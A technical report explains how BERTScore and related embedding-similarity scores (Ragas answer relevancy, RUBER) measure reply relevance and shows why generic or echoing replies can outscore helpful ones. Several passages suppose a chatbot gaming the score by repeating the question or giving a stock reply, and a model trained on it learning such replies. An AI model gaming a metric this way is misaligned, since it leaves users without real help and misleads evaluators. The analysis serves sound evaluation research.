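# Embedding Similarity as a Measure of Response Relevance, and Why It Rewards Generic Answers

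## What is BERTScore, and what does it mean for a reply to be relevant?

Embedding similarity measures how close two texts are in meaning. A language model converts each text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and a formula compares them. Developers of chatbots and other dialogue systems use the result to estimate relevance, counting a reply as relevant if its embeddings are close to those of the user's question. The calculation takes little computing power and needs no human rater.

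Such a score is usually low for a reply about the wrong subject, but it is less reliable for distinguishing an answer from an evasion. A reply that only repeats the words of the question stays very close to it, and can score higher than a reply that solves the user's problem. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known score of this family for a different task, comparing a machine's translation with a human one.

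### From words to vectors

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. A common word is usually one token. BERT, the 2018 Google model that BERTScore is named after, splits rare words that are missing from its vocabulary into shorter strings of letters that the vocabulary contains.

The model then assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers (768 of them in the smaller version of BERT). The vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions. BERT learns to produce these numbers during training, when it processes a very large body of text with some of the words hidden and adjusts its internal settings until it predicts the hidden words well. Tokens that fit into similar gaps tend to get arrows that point in similar directions. "Car" and "automobile" do, as intended, but so do "Monday" and "Tuesday", even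 though they name different days.

Older methods gave each word one fixed vector. BERT produces contextual embeddings, in which a token's vector depends on the words around it. Each layer of the network mixes information from the rest of the text into every token, so "log" gets a different vector in "log in as admin" than in "put a log on the fire". Pooling the token vectors, for instance by averaging them, gives a single vector for a whole sentence.

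Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them. For vectors **a** and **b** it is

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

where the top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. Take (3, 4) and (4, 3). The products add up to 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Two arrows that point the same way have a cosine of 1, two at right angles have 0, and two that point in opposite directions have −1. Length plays no part. If a program first shrinks or stretches every vector to length 1, as BERTScore does, the bottom line disappears and the cosine is simply the sum of products.

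### How BERTScore matches tokens

BERTScore takes two texts, a reference *x* and a candidate. The reference is a text that a person has written or approved, and the candidate is the text under test. The program computes the cosine between every token of one and every token of the other, and then pairs each token with its most similar counterpart. Several tokens may share the same partner. Write *s*ᵢⱼ for the cosine between token *i* of the reference and token *j* of the candidate, *m* for the number of tokens in the reference and *n* for the number in the candidate. Three numbers follow:

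$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j} s_{ij} \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i} s_{ij} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall, *R*, is the average similarity between each token in the reference and its closest match in the candidate. It falls when the candidate leaves out part of the reference. Precision, *P*, is calculated the same way, but matches each candidate token to the reference, so it falls when the candidate adds material that the reference doesn't contain. *F*₁ is the harmonic mean of the two, which lies closer to the lower one.

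Suppose the reference is "press the button" and the candidate is "push button". In this invented example, "press" and "push" have a cosine of 0.9, the two "buttons" have 0.95, and the closest match for "the" is "button", at 0.6. Recall is the average of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95, about 0.82. Precision is the average of just 0.9 and 0.95, about 0.93, because the candidate has only two tokens. *F*₁ is 0.87. The missing "the" lowers recall, but precision doesn't penalize the candidate for being short.

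It seems odd that "the" should count for as much as "button", and Zhang and colleagues offer an optional correction, weighting by inverse document frequency (idf). Given a collection of *M* reference sentences, the weight of a token *w* is

$$\mathrm{idf}(w) = -\log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\left[w \in x^{(i)}\right]$$

The symbol 𝕀 stands for 1 if the token occurs in the sentence and 0 if it does not, so the sum counts the sentences that contain *w*. A token that occurs in every sentence gets weight 0. One that occurs in half of them gets about 0.7, and one that occurs in a hundredth of them gets about 4.6 (with natural logarithms). Recall then becomes a weighted average, in which idfᵢ is the weight of token *i* of the reference:

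$$R_{\mathrm{idf}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{idf}_i\,\max_{j} s_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{idf}_i}$$

Precision changes in the same way. The weights come from the references alone, so they are the same for every system tested on those references. Zhang and colleagues distribute the score as free software, and on its *BERTScore* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, they warn that idf becomes inaccurate when the set of references is small.

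A second adjustment, baseline rescaling, concerns how the numbers look. A cosine can in principle fall anywhere between −1 and 1, yet BERTScores crowd into a narrow band near the top. To spread them out, Zhang and colleagues paired a million random sentences with a million others from a crawl of the web, separately for each language and model, and averaged the scores of these unrelated pairs. With that average as the baseline *b*, the rescaled recall is

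$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - b}{1 - b}$$

and precision and *F*₁ get the same treatment. In the worked example on PyPI, a raw *F*₁ of 0.959 becomes 0.759. Solving the formula for *b* with those two figures gives about 0.83, which means that two English sentences with nothing to do with each other already score roughly 0.83 on the raw scale. A raw BERTScore of 0.85 can sound like strong agreement and indicate almost none. Rescaling moves the numbers without changing their order, so it cannot make the score better at telling good texts from bad ones.

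The score also depends on which model supplies the vectors and which of its layers they come from. For English, the software's default is layer 17 of 24 in RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT. Zhang and colleagues picked that layer because its scores agreed best with human ratings of translations, though they now recommend a newer model, DeBERTa, over RoBERTa-large. With the older models, the software cuts off any text after 510 tokens. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning in language models, gets round that limit by using a newer encoder, ModernBERT, and feeding it long texts in overlapping windows of 8,192 tokens. It then matches tokens across the full length of both texts. Scores from different set-ups are not comparable, so the software prints a code identifying the model, layer and options for users to report.

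### What the score was built for

Before BERTScore, the usual way to grade a machine translation was BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with a reference. It fails on paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares two opening words with the reference and the second shares only "cars". BERTScore matches words by their vectors, so it can pair "imported" with "foreign". It was designed to measure semantic equivalence, meaning whether the candidate means the same as the reference. Its precision should therefore penalize additions, since a translator shouldn't add anything.

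Zhang and colleagues tested how closely BERTScore matched human judgments of the output of 363 systems. Of these, 351 were translation systems from the 2016, 2017 and 2018 rounds of WMT, an annual conference that collects machine translations and human ratings of them. The other 12 were photo-captioning systems from a 2015 competition.

On single sentences, BERTScore agreed with human rankings more closely than BLEU did. For German into English, Kendall's rank correlation with the human ranking (1 for identical order, 0 for no correlation) rose from 0.415 with BLEU to 0.550 with BERTScore's *F*₁. For Chinese into English it rose from 0.178 to 0.264, which is still weak. When the task was to grade whole systems by averaging over many sentences, both scores usually had correlations above 0.95. The exception was Turkish into English, where the correlation was 0.499 for BERTScore's *F*₁ and 0.657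 for BLEU, though with only five systems to compare, misjudging one can produce a gap that large.

The results for captions were less consistent. People had judged what share of each system's captions were at least as good as a human's. BERTScore's recall correlated with that share at 0.888, while BLEU's correlation was close to zero. Idf weighting raised recall's correlation to 0.917, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that people care most about the content words. But precision's correlation was −0.105, which lowered the figure for *F*₁ to 0.322, plausibly because a caption can get high precision by saying very little. Their general recommendation to use *F*₁ therefore rests on the translation results. In another experiment, with shortened texts, recall correlated better with people's ratings of how well the meaning was preserved (0.64, against 0.36 for precision), while precision did better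 on grammar.

BERTScore can rank a translation much higher than human raters do when the translation gets an important detail wrong. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations by how close each was to its reference. One reference named poor knowledge of German as an obstacle to finding work, but the machine translation said "English" instead. Human ratings placed this translation 558th, while BERTScore placed it 131st. BERTScore also overrated a translation that moved a border closure from Monday to Tuesday. It handled scrambled sentences, such as "Flights from Florida to New York" for "Flights from New York to Florida", better than BLEU, which did little better than guessing on a set of such pairs.

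BERTScore has performed reasonably well at its original task. For the 2024 round of WMT's competition for machine translation metrics, *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports that BERTScore had an average correlation with human judgment of 0.617, compared with 0.589 for BLEU and 0.721 for MetricX-24-Hybrid, a metric trained on human ratings. The 2025 round had 16 language pairs and harder texts. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that BERTScore and two other simple reference-based metrics did best on single segments, ahead of the trained metrics. The paper calls this result surprising and offers no settled explanation for it. Large language models did best at ranking whole systems.

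All of this evidence comes from comparing a candidate with a reference. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), a review of ways to measure meaning, still lists the need for a reference sentence among the score's limitations. References are hard to find in open conversation because a question can have many good answers that look nothing alike, so some evaluators use the user's query instead. The tests on the 363 systems did not cover that use.

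### What dialogue researchers mean by relevance

BERTScore can measure the quality of a translation because a translation should mean the same as its reference. A reply should not mean the same as the question, so when BERTScore compares the two, the score is usually taken to measure relevance instead.

Researchers have used the word "relevance" loosely. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, reviewed 20 papers on chat systems and found 21 differently named qualities that the papers asked human raters to judge, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. Five of the names, "appropriateness", "coherence", "context coherence", "logic" and "sensibleness", meant much the same as "relevance", but the instructions to raters differed. One paper asked whether the reply was relevant to the query, another whether it made sense in context, and a third whether it was appropriate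 in grammar, topic and logic. Finch and Choi combined the group under a single definition, that responses are relevant if they are "on-topic with the immediate dialogue history".

Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz (2022), in *Relevance in Dialogue*, describe this as the common definition. They write that fluency and interest matter a great deal to the quality of a conversation but should not affect its relevance score. They also agree with earlier work that relevance alone does not establish quality.

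Relevance is easy to confuse with informativeness, correctness and helpfulness. Finch and Choi define informativeness as producing "unique and non-generic information that is specific to the dialogue context". Correctness is accuracy about the real world. Finch and Choi left it off their final list of eight qualities because, they argued, it applies only to systems meant to convey facts. That made sense for the chatbots of 2020 but looks dated now that people consult assistants about medicines and tax. Helpfulness is also missing from the list, and the nearest entry is "engagingness", which includes whether a response fulfils the user's goals. In this report, a helpful reply is one that gets the person who asked closer to what they wanted.

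Under the narrow definition, a vague reply is fully relevant if it is about the right subject, so a high relevance score for it is correct. It is a mistake if a better answer to the same question scores lower, or if somebody reads the score as a measure of helpfulness.

### Four replies to one question

As a running example, suppose a user asks, "How do I reset the password on my router?" and gets four replies.

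| Reply | Wording | On-topic? | Informative? | Helpful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, specific helpful | "Hold the recessed button for ten seconds, then log in as admin." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, generic on-topic | "There are many ways to reset a router password, and it depends on your router." | Yes | Hardly | No |
| C, specific off-topic | "The 14:05 ferry to Mull leaves from pier two." | No | Not about the question | No |
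| D, content-free | "I'm not sure, it depends." | Debatable | No | No |

Most people would put A first and C last. Reply A might be wrong for a particular router, where the button needs thirty seconds or the factory login has another name, but it gives the user something to try. Reply B is true of almost any router but doesn't help the user. Reply C is the most precise of the four, with a time, a destination and a pier, and it may be correct. It would count as informative under some older rater instructions, which covered only unique words or varied clauses. Finch and Choi's definition excludes it because the information has to bear on the conversation.

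Reply D is hard to call on-topic because it names no subject, but it is a possible response to this question, unlike the reply about the ferry. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz had the same difficulty with "i don't know", and they point out that its relevance varies with the context.

A person can tell that reply A is on-topic because they know that routers have recessed buttons and that pressing one restores the factory password. This is much harder to tell from the wording alone, because reply A does not contain "reset", "password" or "router", and reply B contains all three.

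## How is similarity between query and reply turned into a relevance score?

BERTScore needs a known good answer, which developers of question-answering systems rarely have for every question. Many of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. People who build RAG systems usually have neither reference answers nor human-labelled data, as *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) points out, but they always have the user's question.

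In open conversation, a reference reply can be a poor guide. *Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings* (Ghazarian, Galstyan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a shopper who is asked "What are you shopping for?" The reference reply mentions a gift for the shopper's mother, and the chatbot's reply is "Some new clothes." Both are natural, but they share no words, so BLEU gives the chatbot's reply a score of zero. Contextual embeddings would reduce the penalty but not remove it, because the two replies mean different things.

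A developer could also ask a large language model to judge the reply. In *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024) advise against relying on this in banking, because the judge may make the same errors as the model it assesses, and a bank would struggle to explain its judgments to a regulator. They prefer similarity scores because anyone can check the arithmetic, and they name BERTScore as one way to assess relevance.

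### What changes when the query replaces the reference

The formulas for BERTScore stay the same when comparing a query with a reply, but recall becomes the share of the query that has a close counterpart in the reply, and precision the share of the reply that has a close counterpart in the query. A word in the reply with no counterpart in the query may be the answer, whereas a word in a translation with no counterpart in the reference is probably an error.

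Suppose the query is "Who wrote Hamlet?" and the reply is "Shakespeare". Assume that each word is one token, that the question mark is ignored, and that "Shakespeare" has cosines of 0.6 with "who", 0.5 with "wrote" and 0.7 with "Hamlet" (invented figures). Recall is the average of the three, 0.6. Precision is 0.7, because it uses the best match for each reply token and the reply has only one. *F*₁ is about 0.65. If the chatbot repeats "Who wrote Hamlet?", *F*₁ is 1.

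A translator should aim for a score of 1, but a chatbot that reached it would be useless. The best replies score lower, but the formula doesn't specify how much lower. Evaluators who use the score anyway rely on the weaker assumption that replies about the right subject tend to contain words related to those in the question.

The optional idf weights change too, since they now depend on how common each word is among the queries. At a router help desk, almost every query contains "router", so that word's weight falls close to zero. The score then depends more on words such as "password" that distinguish one query from another.

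### Scores that compare the two texts directly

Computing BERTScore between the query and the reply is the simplest option for anyone who already has the software. Published examples from 2025 and 2026 that do exactly this and call the result relevance are hard to find. Recent papers more often replace BERTScore's usual reference text with another text that the output should resemble.

*CiteFix* (2025) uses BERTScore to repair citations in the answers of RAG systems. It calculates the precision of each factual claim against a retrieved document. Precision suits this task because a document that supports a claim should contain something close to each part of it. *All for law and law for all* (2025), which tests a RAG system for legal research, also compares answers with the retrieved passages, using vectors from a model trained on legal text.

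*TrueReason* (2025) comes closer to measuring relevance. It describes an educational system that generates questions and uses BERTScore to compare each one with an existing question on the intended topic. Early trials gave inflated scores because words like "what" and "why" matched even when the topics differed, so the developers removed such common words before scoring. But two questions on the same topic should resemble each other, whereas an answer must supply what the question lacks. None of these three uses requires the new text to do that.

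Another approach is to pool each text into a single vector and take one cosine. With averaging, a query *q* of *m* tokens and a reply *r* of *n* tokens give

$$\mathbf{e}(q) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{q}_i \qquad \mathbf{e}(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{r}_j \qquad \text{relevance} = \cos\big(\mathbf{e}(q),\mathbf{e}(r)\big)$$

BERTScore compares individual tokens and then averages the similarities, while pooling averages the token vectors first and makes a single comparison. Pooling is faster, and an evaluator can store the vectors and reuse them, but it hides which words produced the result. In a conversation, *q* can be the user's last message or everything said so far. If it is everything said so far, the average in a long conversation blends every subject that has come up.

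*Towards AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2025) defines "contextual relevance" in nearly this way. Language models wrote introductions for research papers, and each introduction's score is its average cosine similarity to its inputs, which are the paper's title, its abstract and every work it cites. If a paper cites 30 works, the title and abstract together make up only a sixteenth of the average. Similarity is a more natural goal here than in question answering because an introduction should draw on its inputs.

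Relari's *BERT Answer Relevance*, a documentation page for the continuous-eval software library, defines its score as the semantic similarity between question and answer, measured with BERT. In its example, the question "Who wrote 'Romeo and Juliet'?" and the answer "Shakespeare wrote 'Romeo and Juliet'" score about 0.81. The two texts share four of their five words, and only the fifth, "Shakespeare", answers the question. The wrong answer "Marlowe wrote 'Romeo and Juliet'" would share the same four words. The page gives no scores for unrelated pairs, so it is hard to know whether 0.81 is high.

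### Matching sentence by sentence

Sudjianto and colleagues adapt BERTScore's matching to whole sentences. Their program splits the query into sentences *q*₁ to *q*ₘ and the answer into sentences *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, and an embedding model turns each sentence into one vector. Every answer sentence then gets the cosine of its closest match in the query:

$$S_{\max}(a_i) = \max_{1 \le j \le m}\cos\big(\mathbf{e}(a_i),\mathbf{e}(q_j)\big)$$

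They offer three ways to combine these values into what they call answer relevancy:

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}S_{\max}(a_i) \qquad S_{\text{wt}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,S_{\max}(a_i) \qquad S_{\text{min}} = \min_{1 \le i \le k}S_{\max}(a_i)$$

The weights *w*ᵢ, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1, let an evaluator count some sentences more than others. An evaluator can use the minimum when every part of the answer has to be relevant.

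A longer version of the router answer might read: "You can reset the password yourself. Hold the recessed button for ten seconds. Then log in as admin." Suppose the three sentences have similarities of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.45 with the query. The plain average is 0.55. If the evaluator gives the middle sentence half the weight and the others a quarter each, the weighted average is 0.51. The minimum is 0.40, from the sentence about the button, which is the instruction the user needs most. Adding sentences can lower the minimum but never raise it, so scoring by the minimum tends to favor short answers.

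Many queries are a single sentence, in which case the maximum is just each answer sentence's cosine with that query. With longer queries, the direction of matching matters. If a user asks "How do I reset the password? Will that erase my settings?", an answer that deals only with the first question can still score high, because each of its sentences closely matches a sentence in the query. Sudjianto and colleagues match in the opposite direction when they score retrieved documents. They find the best match in the documents for each query sentence, and the minimum of these scores would show that nothing had been found about the settings. They don't use that direction for answers, though a separate completeness score measures how much of the retrieved material an answer covers.

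Evaluators can also convert the raw score into an estimated probability that a person would approve of the answer. They collect human labels for a sample of answers and fit a model, such as a logistic regression, that maps scores to probabilities. As with baseline rescaling, this conversion can't change the order of two answers if it always rises with the score.

### Comparing questions with questions

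Es and colleagues avoid comparing an answer with a question. Their software, Ragas, asks a language model to read the answer and write questions that it would fit. It then compares those questions with the one the user asked. If the user's question is *q* and the generated questions are *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, the score is

$$AR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(\mathbf{e}(q),\mathbf{e}(q_i)\big)$$

In the original experiments, GPT-3.5 generated the questions and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 produced the embeddings. Ragas' current documentation, *Response Relevancy*, gives a default of three questions. Its first example is the question "When was the first super bowl?", with an answer that includes the date January 15, 1967. A language model can easily work back from that answer to a question about when the game took place, and the score is 0.917. Comparing the answer directly with the query might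 have lowered the score because the query contains no date, but this method compares the query with the generated questions, which leave the date out.

The method can also detect some incomplete answers. In the documentation's example, a user asks where France is and what its capital is, and the low-relevance answer is "France is in western Europe." The questions a model would write from that answer are all about location, so they match only half of what the user asked. Extra material should also lower the score, because the model would write questions about things the user didn't ask.

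Es and colleagues exclude factual accuracy from their definition of relevance. An answer that wrongly put the first Super Bowl in 1968 would lead to the same generated questions as the correct answer, and much the same score. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect on 715 questions about telecommunications standards. Average answer relevance was 0.78 when the system retrieved the right passage and 0.74 when it retrieved a wrong one, while factual correctness, measured against reference answers, fell from 0.77 to 0.24. A high relevance score therefore doesn't show that an answer is correct.

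The scores also depend heavily on the embedding model. Roychowdhury and colleagues got an average of 0.90 with one embedding model and 0.78 with another, using the same language model to write the questions and counting only cases where the right passage had been retrieved. After they adapted the second embedding model to telecommunications texts, its average fell to 0.55. They also found that some generated questions were wrong and others were trivial rewordings. They concluded that the score is hard to interpret as an absolute quantity.

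### The rule for noncommittal answers

An evasive answer can make the original question easy to reconstruct. In the router example, reply B is "There are many ways to reset a router password, and it depends on your router." A model given this reply would probably write "How do I reset a router password?", which is almost exactly what the user asked. Reply A mentions a recessed button and an admin login but no router, so the questions generated from it might be about some other device.

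The Ragas code contains a safeguard that appears in neither the formula of the 2023 paper nor that of the current documentation. *All for law and law for all* describes it. Besides writing questions, the language model classifies the answer as committal or noncommittal, and the program multiplies the score of a noncommittal answer by 0:

$$AR = c \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(\mathbf{e}(q),\mathbf{e}(q_i)\big), \qquad c = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if the answer is noncommittal}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

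A prompt of this type in GeneNetwork's *Answer Relevancy* defines a noncommittal answer as one that is "evasive, vague, or ambiguous", and gives "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" as examples. The model judges the answer again each time it writes a question. The score becomes 0 only if the model flags the answer as noncommittal every time, according to NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, which documents a separate program that copies the Ragas method.

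Reply D, "I'm not sure, it depends", closely resembles the examples in the prompt and would almost certainly get 0. Reply B is harder to predict. The word "vague" fits it, but it is a full sentence about routers and passwords, unlike "I don't know". If the model flags it every time, it gets 0. Otherwise it keeps its similarity score, which may be close to 1. An answer that is only somewhat vague cannot receive a partial penalty.

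The multiplier can dominate the average. When the legal researchers recalculated their scores without it, both prompts scored around 0.9. The earlier differences came mainly from how often each prompt led to a noncommittal answer. Raising the number of generated questions from three to five made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that they could not use the metric to identify the best set-up.

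The rule also wrongly gives 0 to some honest answers. Roychowdhury and colleagues note that a RAG system should decline to answer if the search has returned the wrong passages. That refusal scores 0, while a confident wrong answer on the right subject keeps its high similarity.

The method is still used despite these problems. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it, and *ragR* (2026) makes it available in the statistical language R. That package's developers convert the scores to a three-point scale to compare them with human ratings. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (2026) uses it to compare ways of cutting documents into passages, alongside a score for whether the passages support the answer's claims. The experiment had to fit on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, so it used small models to write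 and embed the questions. The choice of embedding model mattered a lot in the telecommunications test, so this experiment's scores are not comparable with those from larger set-ups.

Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (*SCORE*, 2026) use a version with five generated questions to test advice about natural hazards such as floods and wildfires. They warn that relevance scores based on similarity can be too high for generic, uninformative answers. They therefore score specificity separately and add a second relevance score, calculated after hiding the topic words.

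### Scorers that learn from real and random replies

A fixed formula such as the cosine can only reward closeness. RUBER (Referenced metric and Unreferenced metric Blended Evaluation Routine), a method from 2018, instead trains a neural network to predict how well a reply fits a query. The unreferenced metric uses only the query and the reply, and the referenced metric compares the reply with a known good one.

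To train the unreferenced part, the developers pair each query from real conversations with the reply that actually followed it, then pair the same queries with replies drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. The network learns to score the real pairs higher than the random ones. Nobody has to rate replies for quality, so the training data is easy to produce.

Ghazarian and colleagues built a version of RUBER that uses BERT, commonly known as BERT-RUBER. The original RUBER used fixed word vectors from an older method, word2vec, and combined them with a recurrent network, which reads the words of a sentence in sequence. BERT-RUBER instead pools BERT's contextual embeddings, either by averaging them or by max pooling, which takes the largest value in each of the 768 positions. The pooled vectors for the query and the reply go into a small network that outputs a number *p* between 0 and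 1.

They also tried a different training objective. RUBER's ranking loss pushes the score of a real pair above that of a random pair, so only the gap between them matters. Cross-entropy loss treats the task as classification, with the label 1 for a real pair and 0 for a random one. For a query *q* with real reply *r*⁺ and random reply *r*⁻, it is

$$L = -\log p(q,r^{+}) - \log\big(1 - p(q,r^{-})\big)$$

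If the network gives the real reply 0.9, the first term is about 0.1. If it also gives the random reply 0.9, the second term is about 2.3, and training adjusts the network to lower that score. Ghazarian and colleagues trained on about 22,000 query-reply pairs from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations. BERT vectors with max pooling and cross-entropy agreed best with human ratings, and adding the referenced part slightly reduced the agreement.

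A trained scorer can give a high score to a reply whose wording is nothing like the query's. Ghazarian and colleagues showed human raters the pair "Can I try this one on?" and "Yes, of course." All three raters gave it the top mark of 5, although the two texts share no words. A network trained on thousands of conversations can learn that the second often follows a request like the first.

What the network learns still depends on the random replies. Most of them are about other subjects, so the network can do well in training by checking whether a reply suits the subject and form of the query. That is enough to reject reply C, about the ferry to Mull. But replies A and B could both have come from a real conversation about a router, and this training doesn't teach the network to prefer the one that solves the problem.

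## Why can a generic reply outscore a helpful one?

A helpful reply has to contain words that the question did not, and those words lower its similarity score. A generic on-topic reply avoids this penalty by reusing the user's words.

### Scoring the router replies

The user asked, "How do I reset the password on my router?" To keep the sums short, we count only content words, and the query has three: "reset", "password" and "router". Suppose a reply word has a cosine of 0.95 with a query word it repeats, 0.60 with a related one and 0.30 with an unrelated one. All three figures are invented, but the first is below 1 because the contextual embedding of "router" changes a little from sentence to sentence.

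Reply B is "There are many ways to reset a router password, and it depends on your router." It has six content words, not counting "many". Four repeat query words ("router" appears twice), while "ways" and "depends" are unrelated. Precision is (4 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.30) / 6, or about 0.73. Every query word appears in the reply, so recall is 0.95, and *F*₁ is 0.83.

Reply A is "Hold the recessed button for ten seconds, then log in as admin." Three of its seven content words ("button", "log" and "admin") are related to the query and the other four are not, so precision is (3 × 0.60 + 4 × 0.30) / 7, or about 0.43. The closest match for each query word is only a related word, so recall is 0.60 and *F*₁ is 0.50.

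| Reply | Repeated words | Related words | Unrelated words | Precision | Recall | *F*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact echo of the query | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, generic on-topic | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| A, specific helpful | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C, specific off-topic | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D, content-free | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The echo scores exactly 1 because it repeats the query's words in the same context, so they get the same vectors. B correctly scores above C, the reply about the ferry, but it also wrongly scores above A. An evaluator who checked the score only against off-topic replies would miss this error.

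The ranking of A and B doesn't depend much on the invented figures. Even if "button", "log" and "admin" were as close to the query as repeated words, at 0.95, reply A would reach only 0.72, because its precision would still be lowered by the four unrelated words that explain what to press and for how long.

### How new information lowers precision

Suppose a reply has *n* tokens and a precision of *P*, and the writer adds one more token. If the new token's closest match in the query has a similarity of *s*, precision changes by

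$$P_{\text{new}} - P = \frac{s - P}{n + 1}$$

Precision falls whenever *s* is less than *P*. If the reply has only restated the question so far, *P* is close to 1 and almost any new word lowers it. Recall can't fall, because each query word keeps its old match unless a better one arrives, but it rises only if the new word is closer to some query word than anything already in the reply. (This ignores the small changes that a new word makes to the vectors of the words around it.)

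A careful writer might restate the question before answering it. "You can reset the password on your router" repeats three words from the question and scores 0.95. Adding the whole of reply A makes the reply useful, but lowers precision to about 0.59 and *F*₁ to 0.72, a loss of nearly a quarter of the score. Ten more unrelated words, perhaps about what to do if the light doesn't blink, would lower *F*₁ to 0.60. Restating the question still helps, since reply A scored only 0.50 without it, but the full answer still scores below reply B.

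Using recall alone would remove the penalty for new words, but B would still outscore A by 0.95 to 0.60. Idf weighting can make the problem worse, because a word that occurs in none of the queries, such as "recessed", gets the largest weight.

### What happens when vectors are pooled

Pooling each text into a single vector has a similar effect. Imagine that a reply's vector is the sum of two parts, one pointing the same way as the query and one at right angles to it, which stands for the new information. If the second part is *k* times as long as the first, the cosine between reply and query is

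$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 when there is no new information, 0.89 when the new part is half as long as the shared part, 0.71 when they are equally long and 0.45 when the new part is twice as long.

Real embedding models don't add up meanings so neatly, but some do give lower scores to texts with extra content. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested retrievers, the embedding models that search systems use to find passages close to a query. For a query asking which series "Lost Verizon" belongs to, one document was a single sentence naming it as an episode of *The Simpsons*, and the other continued with the air date and the plot. Over 250 such queries, the retrievers tended to score the shorter document higher, even though both contained the answer.

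### The best single reply to every question

A lazy chatbot could give the same reply to everyone. With pooled vectors, it is possible to work out which direction that reply should point in to get the highest average score. Let the queries have embeddings **q**₁ to **q**_N, all of length 1, and let the fixed reply have the unit vector **r**. The cosine of two unit vectors is their dot product, so the average score is

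$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{q}_i \;=\; \mathbf{r}\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{q}_i\Big) \;=\; \mathbf{r}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} \;=\; \|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|\cos\theta$$

Here **μ** is the mean of the query vectors and θ is the angle between **r** and **μ**. The length of **μ** depends only on the queries, so the chatbot can change nothing but the angle. The average is highest when θ is 0, which means that the best fixed reply points along the mean of the queries. Its average score is then the length of the mean, ‖**μ**‖. (If the mean happens to be zero, all fixed replies do equally badly.)

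If two queries have the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), their mean is (0.6, 0), so the best fixed reply is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6 with each query. A reply that matched the first query perfectly would score 1 on that query and −0.28 on the second, for an average of 0.36.

That 0.36 is also 0.6 squared, and the match is no accident. Multiplying out the square of the mean gives

$$\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{q}_j$$

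which is the average cosine between two queries picked at random, including the occasional case of picking the same one twice. A reply along the mean direction therefore scores higher, on average, than a randomly chosen query does.

The proof applies only to fixed replies. A chatbot that adapts its reply to each user can do better than any fixed reply by repeating the question, which scores 1 every time. There may also be no text whose embedding points along the mean. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, found that the area around the center of a collection of embeddings is almost empty and that texts cluster by topic. They also found that queries from different datasets tend to lie near one another because they share the form of a question.

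The result matters most for a service with a single subject. The queries at a router help desk all concern routers, so their mean direction reflects what they have in common. A stock reply about the many possible causes of router trouble would probably be closer to that mean than any specific instruction, and a model trained on such a score might learn to give stock replies. Users of a general assistant ask about subjects as different as routers, tax and pasta, so a reply close to the mean direction of their queries would be hard to write.

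### How crowded are the embeddings?

If vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine between two random ones would be about 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this average for random words in BERT, GPT-2 and the older model ELMo, and found it above 0 in every layer except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose to almost 1 in the last layer. Researchers call this unevenness anisotropy and often picture the vectors as lying inside a narrow cone. Zhang and colleagues suspected a similar cause when they saw BERTScores bunched in a small range.

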